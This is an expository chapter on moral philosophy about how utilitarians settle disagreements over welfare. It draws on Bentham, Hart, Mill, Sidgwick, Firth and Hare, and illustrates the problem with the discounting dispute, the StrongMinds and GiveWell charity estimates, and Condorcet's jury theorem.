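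Some utilitarians define the right action by its expected results, given the agent's evidence, and Railton notes that his main arguments would also work on that definition. Under it, two people with different evidence can disagree about what to do and both be right. If one member of the crew heard a radio message reporting four people on the southern boat and another heard nothing, each might be right to favour a different direction, even though the lifeboat can go only one way.

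### Bentham's two outcomes

Bentham thought the principle of utility was true and expected it to improve arguments. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he attacked the jurist William Blackstone for writing that no one should allow human laws to contradict the law of nature. He argued that nobody had offered a test for telling a law that contradicts nature from one that is merely unwise, so Blackstone's doctrine would encourage a man to take up arms "against any law whatever that he happens not to like".

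Bentham described two people arguing over whether a legislature has the authority to pass a certain law, and said that they may go on like this for ever. If they argued about utility instead, one would say that the law would do a certain amount of harm and the other that it would do less. They would then be disagreeing about what he called "future fact", the probability of various future events. The only evidence about such events is what happened in similar cases in the past, and Bentham thought that people often disagree simply because one of them has missed some of it. Two people quarrelling over a proposed salt tax, for example, can find out what poor families ate the last time a government taxed salt.

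In the original text, he says the parties may come to agree about the probabilities, or may see, after discussing the real grounds of the dispute, "that no agreement was to be hoped for". Even then, he thought, they would know exactly where they differed, and each could recognise that the other might be sincere. Two paragraphs later he is more optimistic and says that people who once clearly understand one another "will not be long ere they agree".

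Bentham also considered what happens when they do not. The chapter is about when people may resist their government, and he answers that they may when resistance seems likely to do less harm than submission. He says he knows of no common signal that would let everyone recognise that moment. Each person has only "his own internal persuasion of a balance of utility on the side of resistance". This comes close to conceding the critic's third premise, but Bentham doesn't seem troubled by it. Hobbes would have been alarmed, because citizens who each rely on their own calculations to decide whether to rebel are in the position he thought would lead to blows.

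Bentham did find one way to supply a common signal. Two countries that unite might agree in writing that their joint government will never pass a certain kind of law. If the wording is clear, everybody can see when the government has passed one. People then only have to judge whether the legislature has passed such a law, which is easier than judging how much harm the law will do.

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus supports part of Bentham's account. Finding out where they differed improved the economists' argument, because Dasgupta and others could test particular numbers instead of accusing one another of not caring about the future. But much of the disagreement was about ethics rather than future facts, since the rate at which each discounted future welfare was mostly an ethical choice.

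Bentham could treat every dispute about utility as factual because he had already decided that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, other utilitarians define welfare as the satisfaction of desires or as a list of goods. Two utilitarians can therefore predict the same future for the cheerful child harmed by lead and still disagree about how good that future is for the child. Bentham's claim does hold for factual disagreements, which are very common, and a council that followed his advice would at least request the water survey before debating anything else.

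### Hart's scorer

Suppose the council gives up on agreeing and appoints a commissioner whose choice between projects is final. A critic might say that the commissioner's opinions have then replaced welfare as the real standard. Benjamin Hoadly, an eighteenth-century bishop, similarly said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote them.

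The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Hoadly in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by comparing courts with the scorers of games. People play many games without an official scorer. They apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree, so few disputes go unresolved. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, a player's own view of the score no longer affects the result, and in that sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it as well as he can. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts because his ruling is final, but he has still made a mistake.

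Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. The scorer therefore cannot make a mistake. A player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say, whereas a cricketer who says his side has 200 runs is applying the same rule as the official scorer.

In this example, the council's commissioner has to choose between the clinic, the water pipes and a fountain outside the town hall. The table gives invented figures for the welfare each would produce, first if welfare is only pleasure and the absence of pain, and then if achievement counts as well.

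| Project | Pleasure and absence of pain | Achievement counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 800 | 800 |
| Water pipes | 300 | 1,200 |
| Fountain | 50 | 50 |

If the commissioner chooses the fountain because his cousin is a sculptor, the city gets the fountain, but he has still made a mistake. The councillors can say so without claiming any power to overrule him, because they are applying the welfare standard rather than predicting what he will announce. Hoadly's argument could explain their complaint only if the council had adopted the rule that the best project is whichever the commissioner picks, and nobody who accepts a welfare standard believes that.

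The choice between the clinic and the pipes is less clear. Hart held that a scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, where anyone can see that a ruling is wrong, and a surrounding area where the scorer has to choose. He thought that even the fundamental rules of the British constitution have such an area. On some questions about the powers of Parliament, he wrote, "there is no answer—only answers", until a court gives one of them authority. If there is no truth about whether achievement is part of welfare, a commissioner who picks the clinic is making a choice that the standard left open, not discovering that the clinic is better, so there is no mistake for anyone to point out.

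So Hart's comparison defends the welfare standard only where that standard has a settled core. There must be some core, since no plausible view of welfare favours the fountain here. The core also limits how far a referee's rulings can depart from the standard. Hart says that if a scorer's rulings depart from the plain meaning of the rule often enough, and the players accept them, the game is no longer cricket. Similarly, a commissioner who keeps choosing fountains is no longer applying a welfare standard, though he may still hold his office.

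A game's scoring rule, however, exists because people accept and use it, which explains why players mostly agree about clear cases. The laws of cricket would cease to exist if all players and umpires abandoned them, whereas the welfare standard, if true, would presumably be true even if everyone rejected it. A utilitarian therefore cannot explain how people recognise the core of the standard by pointing out that they made it. She needs another explanation of how we know what is good for people, and Waldron's moral realists could not agree on one.

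### Two people who believe in the same right

Defenders of utilitarianism can also reply that every moral theory has this difficulty. Suppose a doctor finds that a man has an inherited heart condition and, without asking him, warns his sister, who may have it too. The man says the doctor has violated his right to confidentiality. The doctor replies that the right never covered information somebody else needs to stay alive. They both believe patients have a right to confidentiality, they know the same facts, and neither has mentioned total welfare. The instruction to respect people's rights does not specify whose view of this right should prevail.

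Bentham saw that the same thing happens even with murder. Blackstone had claimed that people must disobey any law that commands it. In a footnote, Bentham replies that murder is killing under certain circumstances, and asks whether human law has the final say on what those circumstances are. If it does, no law could ever command murder, because any killing the law required would not count as murder. Otherwise, each citizen must decide for himself which killings are murders, which Bentham thought would end all human law. He similarly argued that granting that a legislature's authority has limits doesn't help two people who disagree about whether a particular law has crossed them.

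The reply works as a defence against rivals who claim to avoid the problem. Someone who rejects utilitarianism because it supplies no referee should reject a theory of rights for the same reason. They should also reject Rawls's principles, since economists disagree about which tax policies satisfy those principles. Believers in rights can also use the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. Railton says that a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, could adapt a number of his arguments.

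But a problem that other moral theories share is still a problem for utilitarianism. The council still has to choose a project, and the hospital still has to tell its doctors what to do next time. The reply also leaves out that some moral theories produce fewer disputes than others. A rule that doctors may never disclose a diagnosis without written consent would settle the case of the heart condition at once, because anyone can check whether the man signed a form. Like Bentham's written agreement between two countries, the rule makes the verdict depend on something everyone can see. A moral theory made up of such rules would leave far fewer disputes than the bare instruction to produce the most welfare. Rawls objected to welfare partly for this reason.

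A utilitarian can adopt the simple rule as a decision procedure if she thinks following it does more good than judging each case separately. Other utilitarians may disagree, because the rule will sometimes leave a sister to die of a condition that her doctor knew about. Still, a hospital that argues once about the rule may avoid arguing about a thousand patients. The only theories that avoid the problem altogether are those on which an action is right *because* some official approves it. These theories work like scorer's discretion, and even then people may disagree about who the official is.

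### When people have to act together

A woman choosing a charity doesn't need a referee. She can use her own judgement of where her money will do the most good, and if she is wrong, her mistake by the utilitarian standard is that another choice would have done more. A lifeboat crew has to act together, so it needs a way to settle disagreements. When half the crew want to go north to one sinking boat and half want to go south to another, they will save nobody if they argue until both boats have sunk.

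With three people to the north and two to the south, tossing a coin would save 2.5 people on average. A coxswain who picks the fuller boat three times out of five would save an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. Both are far better than arguing, so every member of the crew who wants to save as many people as possible has a reason to want somebody or something to decide. The welfare standard gives people a reason to have a referee when delay is harmful and they must all do the same thing. Whether a crew member who is sure that the coxswain has chosen wrongly should row anyway is a further question. A moral standard can be true without a referee, but the crew have a reason to want one even though they don't doubt the standard.

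Their dispute has a correct answer, because there was some number of people on each boat. If there is a truth about what welfare is, the councillors' dispute about the cheerful child has a correct answer too, and one of them is mistaken. If there is no such truth, neither the clinic nor the pipes is "the project that produces the most welfare". The standard would still rule out the fountain, but the critic would be right that it cannot settle the choice between the other two, because there would be no correct answer, not even an unknown one.

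Railton holds that an action can be right whatever anyone believes about it, but he still has to rely on judges to find out what is good, and on his own judgement to choose those judges. He thinks that several things are good in themselves, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty, and that the right action is the one that contributes most to their weighted sum. To find out what belongs on the list, he would imagine two lives that differ in only one respect and ask whether rational, well-informed and widely experienced people would prefer one of them. Nobody fully meets that description, so he says that we have to give more weight to the judgements of those who come closest. He then corrects himself, because we can only listen to "those we think better approximate these conditions".

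## Deferring to experts and ideal judges

Mill had already tried to say who the better judges are. Critics complained that a theory that values only pleasure would have to rank a contented pig above a troubled philosopher. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that two pleasures should be compared by people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, the difference in quality outweighs any difference in quantity. If they disagree, he wrote, the majority's judgement "must be admitted as final".

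This is a form of *expert deference*, which means accepting the judgement of people one considers better judges than oneself. It meets the critics' demand to state whose verdict counts, but it will end disputes only if people who disagree about welfare can agree on who the experts are.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill wants judges who know both pleasures equally well and are equally capable of enjoying them, so having tried each once is not enough. They must set aside any feeling that they have a moral duty to prefer one, and they should be in the habit of observing their own experience. The pig and the fool do not qualify because they know only one side of the comparison.

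Mill says the same test applies to quantity, which has no more objective measure. If two people dispute whether toothache or earache hurts more, they can only ask those who have had both. Pains differ in kind from one another, and all of them differ in kind from pleasures, so they can't be measured on a common scale. Likewise, only people who have run a marathon can judge whether the pleasure is worth the sore knees. Mill concludes that anyone who trusts experienced people about quantity should trust them about quality too. He is right that the two depend on the same kind of testimony, but a sceptic could equally conclude that both are unreliable.

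Mill's word "final" does not have to mean infallible. Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to Mill, points out that a judge calls a pain intense because it is intense, and that nobody thinks the verdict makes it so. He reads the verdicts on quality the same way, as evidence about something already true. On this reading, the majority's verdict is final like that of Hart's scorer, in that it ends the dispute for practical purposes but may still be mistaken.

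The best-known complaint about the test is that it is circular. Mill explains why some people who know both pleasures choose the lower one. He says some give in to temptation, like drinkers who ruin their health though they know health is the greater good. Others love poetry when young and later care only for comfort, and Mill believes they lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they gave it up. He calls that capacity "a very tender plant", which dies without nourishment.

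Suppose ten people loved both opera and darts at age twenty. By age fifty, four prefer opera and six prefer darts, so darts has the majority. But if Mill infers from their preference that the six can no longer appreciate opera, they stop being competent judges, and opera wins by four votes to none. Opera would win this way as long as one person still preferred it, so the vote would not test whether opera is better.

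Mill can avoid the circle if he can detect lost capacity without looking at what people prefer. Sometimes this is possible. A man who has gone deaf cannot judge opera, so it is fair to exclude him. One could also check whether the six still notice when a soprano is flat. If they do, and they still prefer darts, Mill has to count their votes. He proposes no such check. He says only that it "may be questioned" whether anyone who stayed equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly chose the lower. This is a guess about human psychology, and his argument depends on it being true.

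Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian, raised a different doubt. Plato had argued that the philosopher's life is the most pleasant because philosophers have also tried sensual pleasures and prefer their own. Sidgwick answered that a philosopher may naturally feel sensual pleasures only weakly. Crisp grants that some people are like this but sees no reason to think everyone is, and adds that many of the philosophers he knows show a real capacity for physical pleasure.

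Crisp is more troubled by the gap between ranking kinds of pleasure and making individual choices. At six o'clock he might have to choose between reading Hegel and drinking a gin and tonic. The judges have had neither of those particular experiences, so they can only report on reading philosophy and drinking in general. If they rank philosophy above any amount of gin, and he follows them every evening, he will read Hegel for as long as he can enjoy it and drink only when he is too tired to go on. That is a strange way to pursue the best life, even for someone who accepts their ranking.

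Mill's judges would be of limited help to the council choosing between a clinic and water pipes. They compare two experiences that one person might have, whereas the council has to compare a woman's pain with a boy's loss of concentration. Someone who had lived with both conditions could say which was worse for her. But a child affected by lead since infancy has no earlier life to compare with his present one, so hardly anyone is competent to say how much the lead has harmed him.

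### When the experts disagree

Mill tells us to follow the majority when competent judges differ. Sidgwick thought their disagreement should also make everyone less sure. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he set out four conditions that a seemingly self-evident moral claim must meet before anyone can treat it as certain. Its terms must be clear, it must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such claims, and other competent people must not deny it. If two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Sidgwick wrote that if he had no more reason to suspect the other person's judgement than his own, comparing the two reduced him "temporarily to a state of neutrality".

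Suppose one councillor is 90% sure that the clinic would do more good, and an equally well-informed colleague is 90% sure that the pipes would. If neither has any special reason to distrust the other, neither can easily justify staying at 90%. Sidgwick's condition would move them both towards 50%. That would be more honest, but it would not settle which project to choose. It also depends on the two being able to recognise each other as equally competent.

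In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that some people are more competent than others at answering moral questions. Philosophers such as C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer had denied that their profession gave them any special authority about right and wrong. Singer replied that they might be right if morality were a fixed code everybody already knew. But someone who wants to work out what to do in a difficult case has to collect the relevant facts, combine them with moral views, and watch for bias in their own favour. A moral philosopher has practice in spotting bad arguments, a good understanding of moral concepts, and time to think about such questions full-time. Singer thought it would be surprising if these advantages did not lead philosophers to sound conclusions more often than other people.

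The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that even if moral experts exist, the rest of us lack a good way to identify them. People who know nothing about meteorology can tell whether a weather forecaster is good at her job by checking, for example, that it rains on about eighty of the hundred days when she announces an 80% chance of rain. To check a moral expert in the same way, we would need to know which of her past verdicts were correct, and if we knew that, we would need her less.

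Some people seem to have impressive records on moral questions. In about 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, Bentham wrote that it should not be a crime. But to count this as a success we have to rely on our own moral view, and anyone who rejects that view will count it as a failure. A council could look for advisers who have judged well in cases that all its members now agree about. That would be some evidence of competence, though skill at those cases may not help with the ones still in dispute.

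McGrath's objection applies to some judgements about welfare more than others, because many of them contain predictions. Others can check an adviser's forecast that the clinic will relieve eight hundred people's pain, but the adviser's judgement that relieving the pain matters more than improving the children's concentration is not a forecast they can check.

### Do philosophers' verdicts depend on the order of the questions?

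Observers can sometimes catch an expert in a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a judge's verdict on a case depends on something irrelevant, such as which case she read first, at least one of the verdicts she might give must be wrong.

In their 2012 paper *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for mistakes of this kind. They gave an online questionnaire to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. It included the puzzle about a runaway trolley, in which one can save five people either by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing someone in front of it. The order of the cases varied between participants, and those who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

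The order affected the philosophers about as much as it did everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is awkward for Singer, because training in philosophy should include learning to apply principles consistently.

In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection reduces the effects of order. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue in question.

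The second study also used a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. When researchers describe the certain programme as one in which 400 people will die, more people choose the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. In the study, the wording affected philosophers' choices too. This matters for a welfare standard because it has to give the same answer under either description.

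The studies record quick answers to stylised cases, and a philosopher who spends three years on a book about risk has more chance to notice inconsistencies than someone filling in a questionnaire. They also measure how stable verdicts are, not how accurate, so a philosopher could be right more often than a lay person even if both shift their verdicts by the same small amount. The studies still count against treating a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case as more reliable than a lay person's.

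### Judges without human failings

Real experts can be ignorant, biased and inconsistent, so a philosopher can appeal instead to an *ideal observer*, an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial and free of errors of reasoning. Roderick Firth gave the standard account in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. He has no personal interests or passions that favour one person over another. He is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's account, "this action is right" means roughly that any such observer would approve of it. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because otherwise the definition would be circular, explaining what is right by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

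R. M. Hare's ideal judge, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), is the "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. An archangel facing a new situation can survey every possible action and its consequences and work out what to do without relying on moral rules. At the other extreme is the "prole", who cannot think critically at all and has to follow simple rules he has learned. Hare thought each of us resembles both to some degree. He argued that people should follow good rules most of the time and try to think like archangels when the rules conflict or the case is very unusual.

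Hare's archangel could tell Robbins's two officials which man should get the meal. He would know what hunger is like for the untouchable and for the Brahmin, and he would give both men's preferences the same weight as his own. Hare thought all archangels would therefore reach the same conclusions.

Richard Brandt objected to Firth in 1955 that two observers might both have all the required qualities and still react differently to the same action, because information and impartiality do not fully determine a person's attitudes. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi in Arizona, where he learned that children sometimes tied strings to the legs of captured birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults did not seem to object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why their attitude differed from his, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but could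 not find one. If no such belief existed, the disagreement might survive even if both sides knew all the facts.

On Firth's definition, an action is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it. So if some would approve of the council's choice of the clinic and others would disapprove, the choice is neither right nor wrong. A defender of Firth can accept this in a few cases. But one fully informed observer may care about children's achievements for their own sake while another cares only about how people's lives feel to them, and that difference would affect many decisions about welfare.

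Hare avoids the problem by making all his archangels aim to satisfy people's preferences, so none of them could hold that an achievement benefits someone who does not want it. Anyone who thinks such achievements are beneficial will say that Hare has described a perfectly informed person who accepts Hare's view of welfare.

Even if all ideal observers would agree, nobody can consult one. Two councillors who accept Firth's definition can each claim to speak for the observer, like Hobbes's business partners. The idea still helps people criticise real judges. The commissioner who chose a fountain because his cousin is a sculptor was not disinterested, and someone who has never looked at the water survey lacks relevant facts. These are reasons to replace a judge with a better one, but once the biased and uninformed judges are gone, the good ones who remain may still disagree.

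### Asking the discounting experts

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje consulted real experts about the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), they surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. They asked each economist for a recommended long-term discount rate, the range of rates he or she would accept, and, separately, the inputs to the discount rate, including δ, the rate at which future welfare itself loses weight.

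The recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, but the median was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the respondents found 2% acceptable. At that rate, the $50,000 project from the earlier example goes ahead, because the damage it prevents is worth about $135,000 today. About 92% of them would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% is within that range, but Nordhaus's 5.5% is well above it. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked about risk-free investments, while he matched his model to the higher returns that investors earn on capital in general.

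So the survey narrowed the dispute about the rate considerably, but it did much less to resolve disagreement about the values behind it. The median for δ was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero, but many respondents gave higher figures. Most did not get their recommended rate by putting their own inputs into Ramsey's formula.

Two economists can agree on a discount rate of 2% for different reasons. Suppose both expect growth of 2% a year. The first sets δ at 0% and η at 1, which gives 0 + 1 × 2 = 2%. The second sets δ at 1% and η at 0.5, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2%. Now suppose new evidence convinces them both that growth will stop. They no longer agree, because the first economist's rate falls to 0% and the second's to 1%. The first now values the prevented damage at $1 million and the second at $368,000.

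Respondents to the 2018 survey were nearly all economists, so Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom later surveyed philosophers too. They put their finding in the title of their 2023 article, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The agreement is encouraging for a government choosing a path, because a conclusion that two professions reach separately is less likely to depend on the habits of one. The different reasons matter when circumstances change, as they did for the two economists above.

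### A dispute about therapy in Uganda

More recently, experts disagreed about StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Uganda and Zambia through group talk therapy led by lay community workers. In 2021 the Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by how much they improve people's subjective well-being, estimated that StrongMinds did 12 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households (95% confidence interval 4 to 24). Later work lowered the estimate to 9.2. In March 2023 the charity evaluator GiveWell published its own assessment. Its best guess was that StrongMinds did 2.3 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, with a range of 0.4 to 7.5.

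Both groups wanted to find the charity that does the most good, and for this comparison both measured good in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. They agreed that therapy initially improves a recipient's mental health by about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person), but they disagreed about nearly everything after that.

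| Input | The institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share left after GiveWell's extra discounts | 100% | 51% |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| People in the household | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Benefit to each other member, as a share of the recipient's | 53% | 15% |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
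| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |
| Compared with cash | 9.2 times | 2.3 times |

GiveWell further discounts the benefit by 20% because participants may say what they think researchers want to hear, 15% because journals tend to publish favourable results, and 25% because programmes usually work less well outside trials. Together, these discounts leave 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.51 of the benefit. The recipient's benefit is then 0.8 × 0.51 × 1.7 = 0.69. Adding 15% of that benefit for each of the 4.3 other household members multiplies it by about 1.6. Converting the result to life satisfaction gives 1.8 WELLBYs per person treated, compared with about 13 using the institute's inputs.

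The largest difference is over the effect on the rest of the household. The institute had relied on three small studies of families in which a child was seriously ill or had been in a road accident. GiveWell thought that therapy for a sick child's mother would help the child more than therapy usually helps a patient's household. A critic had also noticed that the institute had misread one of the studies, in which the parents' depression scores rose, not fell. The institute accepted the correction and lowered its figure for the household effect from 53% to 38%, which reduced its overall estimate to 7.5 times cash. If GiveWell had used 38% and kept its other inputs, its estimate would have risen from 2.3 to about 3.7.

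The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) sorts GiveWell's reductions by how well the evidence supports them. The institute judged that only 5% of the total reduction had clear support. It was sympathetic to another 45% but unsure how large it should be, rejected 35% because its researchers had different intuitions, and thought the evidence did not support the remaining 15%. It could check one reduction directly. GiveWell had applied a 20% discount because it assumed that depressed people's life-satisfaction scores vary less than other people's, but in four datasets the institute found that they varied slightly more on average.

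They also had a reason to distrust expert guesses. Researchers in another study of therapy had asked about 200 experts to predict the therapy's effect four and a half years later, and the median prediction was nearly a third too low.

Two major revisions later, however, the institute's estimate matched GiveWell's. McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2024), in *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, used 84 randomised trials of therapy in poorer countries and estimated the effect at 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated. GiveWell had estimated 1.8, after discounts that the institute had mostly called unproven. The institute still gave a higher estimate than GiveWell of cost-effectiveness relative to cash, at 5.3 times, mainly because the cost of treating a person had fallen to about $45. Part of the match may be luck, since StrongMinds had changed its programme by then.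 Still, better evidence closed a gap that had started at 8.7 WELLBYs.

### The trial both sides were waiting for

In 2023 both groups said they were waiting for a large randomised trial of a StrongMinds programme. J-PAL's *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers* describes the trial's design, which involved 1,914 Ugandan girls aged 13 to 19 at risk of depression. The researchers randomly assigned the areas around 106 community clubs to group therapy, therapy followed by a cash payment, or neither.

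Baird, Ozler and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, found that therapy raised the share of girls with only minimal depression a year later by a little more than 5 percentage points. In the comparison group, that share was between 18% and 28%, depending on the scale. At two years they could no longer detect an effect. After a year, girls who also received cash were 10 percentage points less likely to have only minimal depression than those who had therapy alone, possibly because the pandemic forced them to spend the money on their families' basic needs.

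If the trial were the only evidence, StrongMinds would produce 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than the 7.55 from cash. McGuire and colleagues gave the trial 20% of the weight. They pointed out that StrongMinds had never worked with out-of-school adolescents, used youth mentors or delivered therapy through a partner organisation, and that 44% of the girls attended no sessions. Those are good reasons for caution, but the use of a partner is now a weaker reason to discount the trial. According to the Happier Lives Institute (2025), StrongMinds now relies entirely on partners to deliver its therapy, including volunteers, government health workers and teachers. The institute said StrongMinds was raising money for a more relevant trial.

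The weight given to the trial has little effect on whether StrongMinds does better than cash. If the institute's figure of 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 is a simple weighted average, the other evidence alone implies about 48. Giving the trial half the weight would reduce the estimate to about 28, still more than three times the figure for cash. StrongMinds would fall to the level of cash only if the trial received about 98% of the weight. People who disagree about how to read the trial can therefore still agree that StrongMinds produces more welfare per dollar than cash.

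### Mosquito nets and the value of a life

In its main conclusion, GiveWell estimated that the therapy charity StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's best options, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Nets mostly save lives and therapy mostly improves them, so an evaluator comparing the two has to decide how much welfare a person loses by dying.

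Both groups can use the same formula for this. It subtracts the *neutral point*, the score at which living is no better than being dead, from a person's expected life satisfaction, then multiplies the result by the years that person would have lived. The formula assumes that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, which not everyone accepts. The institute put average life satisfaction among the people concerned at 4.95, the years gained at 50 and the cost of preventing a death at $3,000. With a neutral point of 0.5, that gives (4.95 − 0.5) × 50 ÷ 3 = 74 WELLBYs per $1,000. Reduced grief and higher incomes add about 6.4.

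Suppose everyone accepts those figures and the institute's later estimate that therapy produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. Then only the neutral point can vary.

| Neutral point | Nets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Therapy, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 40 | Nets |
| 2 | 56 | 40 | Nets |
| 3 | 39 | 40 | Therapy, barely |
| 4 | 22 | 40 | Therapy |

No trial of therapy or nets would show which row is correct. Researchers can ask people at what score life stops being worth living, and the institute has begun doing so, but someone still has to decide whether the answers fix the neutral point or are only opinions about it. Moral experts can help by showing what each proposed neutral point implies. If it is 4, someone whose satisfaction will stay at 3.9 for life would be no worse off dead, and a person who finds that monstrous has a reason to choose a lower number. Like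 Dasgupta's argument about saving, this reasoning rules out some values but doesn't establish which of the others is correct.

A disagreement of the same kind was hidden in one of the technical inputs. GiveWell discounted the benefits by 10% because a reduction in depression may produce a smaller improvement in life satisfaction. The institute's researchers replied that they cared more about how happy people feel than about how satisfied they say they are, and that measures of depression were probably closer to happiness, so they saw no reason for a discount. They agreed that GiveWell was right to apply one if life satisfaction was what mattered.

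The experts here could settle what a treatment costs, whether a study had been misread and, with enough trials, roughly how much therapy helps. Both sides assumed, without argument, that one point of life satisfaction is worth the same to everybody, much as Robbins had advised economists to state an assumption of equal capacity and carry on. On the value of a life, the institute praised GiveWell's social scientists in its technical reply but added, "I’m not sure that should privilege their philosophical intuitions". The institute did not privilege its own intuitions either, but published results for a range of neutral points and views about death and left donors to choose among them.

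## Combining many people's judgements

A donor with $1,000 can choose from the institute's range of results according to the neutral point she believes in. A government with one health budget cannot let every citizen do that, and a charity evaluator usually has to publish a single ranking. They can combine several people's judgements by a rule, which economists and philosophers call *aggregation*, instead of following one expert. Someone still has to decide what to combine, even though a rule that counts everybody seems to avoid the need to identify the best judge. A group can combine its members' beliefs about what an action will cause, their values (how good or bad each effect would be), or their verdicts on the action itself.

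The choice matters even if the group only takes simple averages. Suppose a finance ministry wants to give Stern and Nordhaus equal say about the $50,000 project that prevents $1 million of damage a century from now.

| What the ministry averages | Discount rate | Value today | Spend $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input (δ, η and g) | 3.3% | $38,000 | No |
| Their discount rates | 3.45% | $32,000 | No |
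| Their valuations of the prevented damage | – | $125,000 | Yes |

A vote on the project would be a tie. Averaging the valuations favours Stern because his figure is sixty times as large as Nordhaus's, so the average is roughly half of Stern's figure. Averaging the rates favours Nordhaus. The two averaging methods give opposite answers even though both treat the two men equally, since swapping their names changes nothing.

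### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for combining verdicts comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With eleven judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

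The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out conditions under which a larger group of judges is more reliable than a smaller one, and the group's chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. There must be two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. Every judge must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The judges must also be independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that the others are. The groups must have an odd number of judges, to avoid ties.

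By the same arithmetic, if each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the group less accurate. A majority vote of three judges is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 25%.

Judges who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they may all have read the same misleading report. Suppose all the judges read the same report, eight out of ten such reports are reliable, and each judge is right 70% of the time after reading a reliable report but only 20% of the time after reading a misleading one. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But a large group will almost always be right when the report is reliable and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so adding more judges cannot raise the group's accuracy much above 80%.

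| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Same accuracy, but all read one report | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 2% |

Considering reliable and misleading reports separately does not repair the theorem. Among judges who have all read the same report, one judge's mistake may not make the next judge's any more likely, in which case their votes are independent. But the judges who read a misleading report are right only 20% of the time, and the theorem needs them to be right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the facts that make one assumption plausible usually make the other false.

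Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem from assumptions that are easier to defend, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. That is reason enough to ask more people about many factual questions. If the council wants to know whether the old pipes release a dangerous amount of lead, it should ask several engineers, preferably ones who have not all relied on the same survey.

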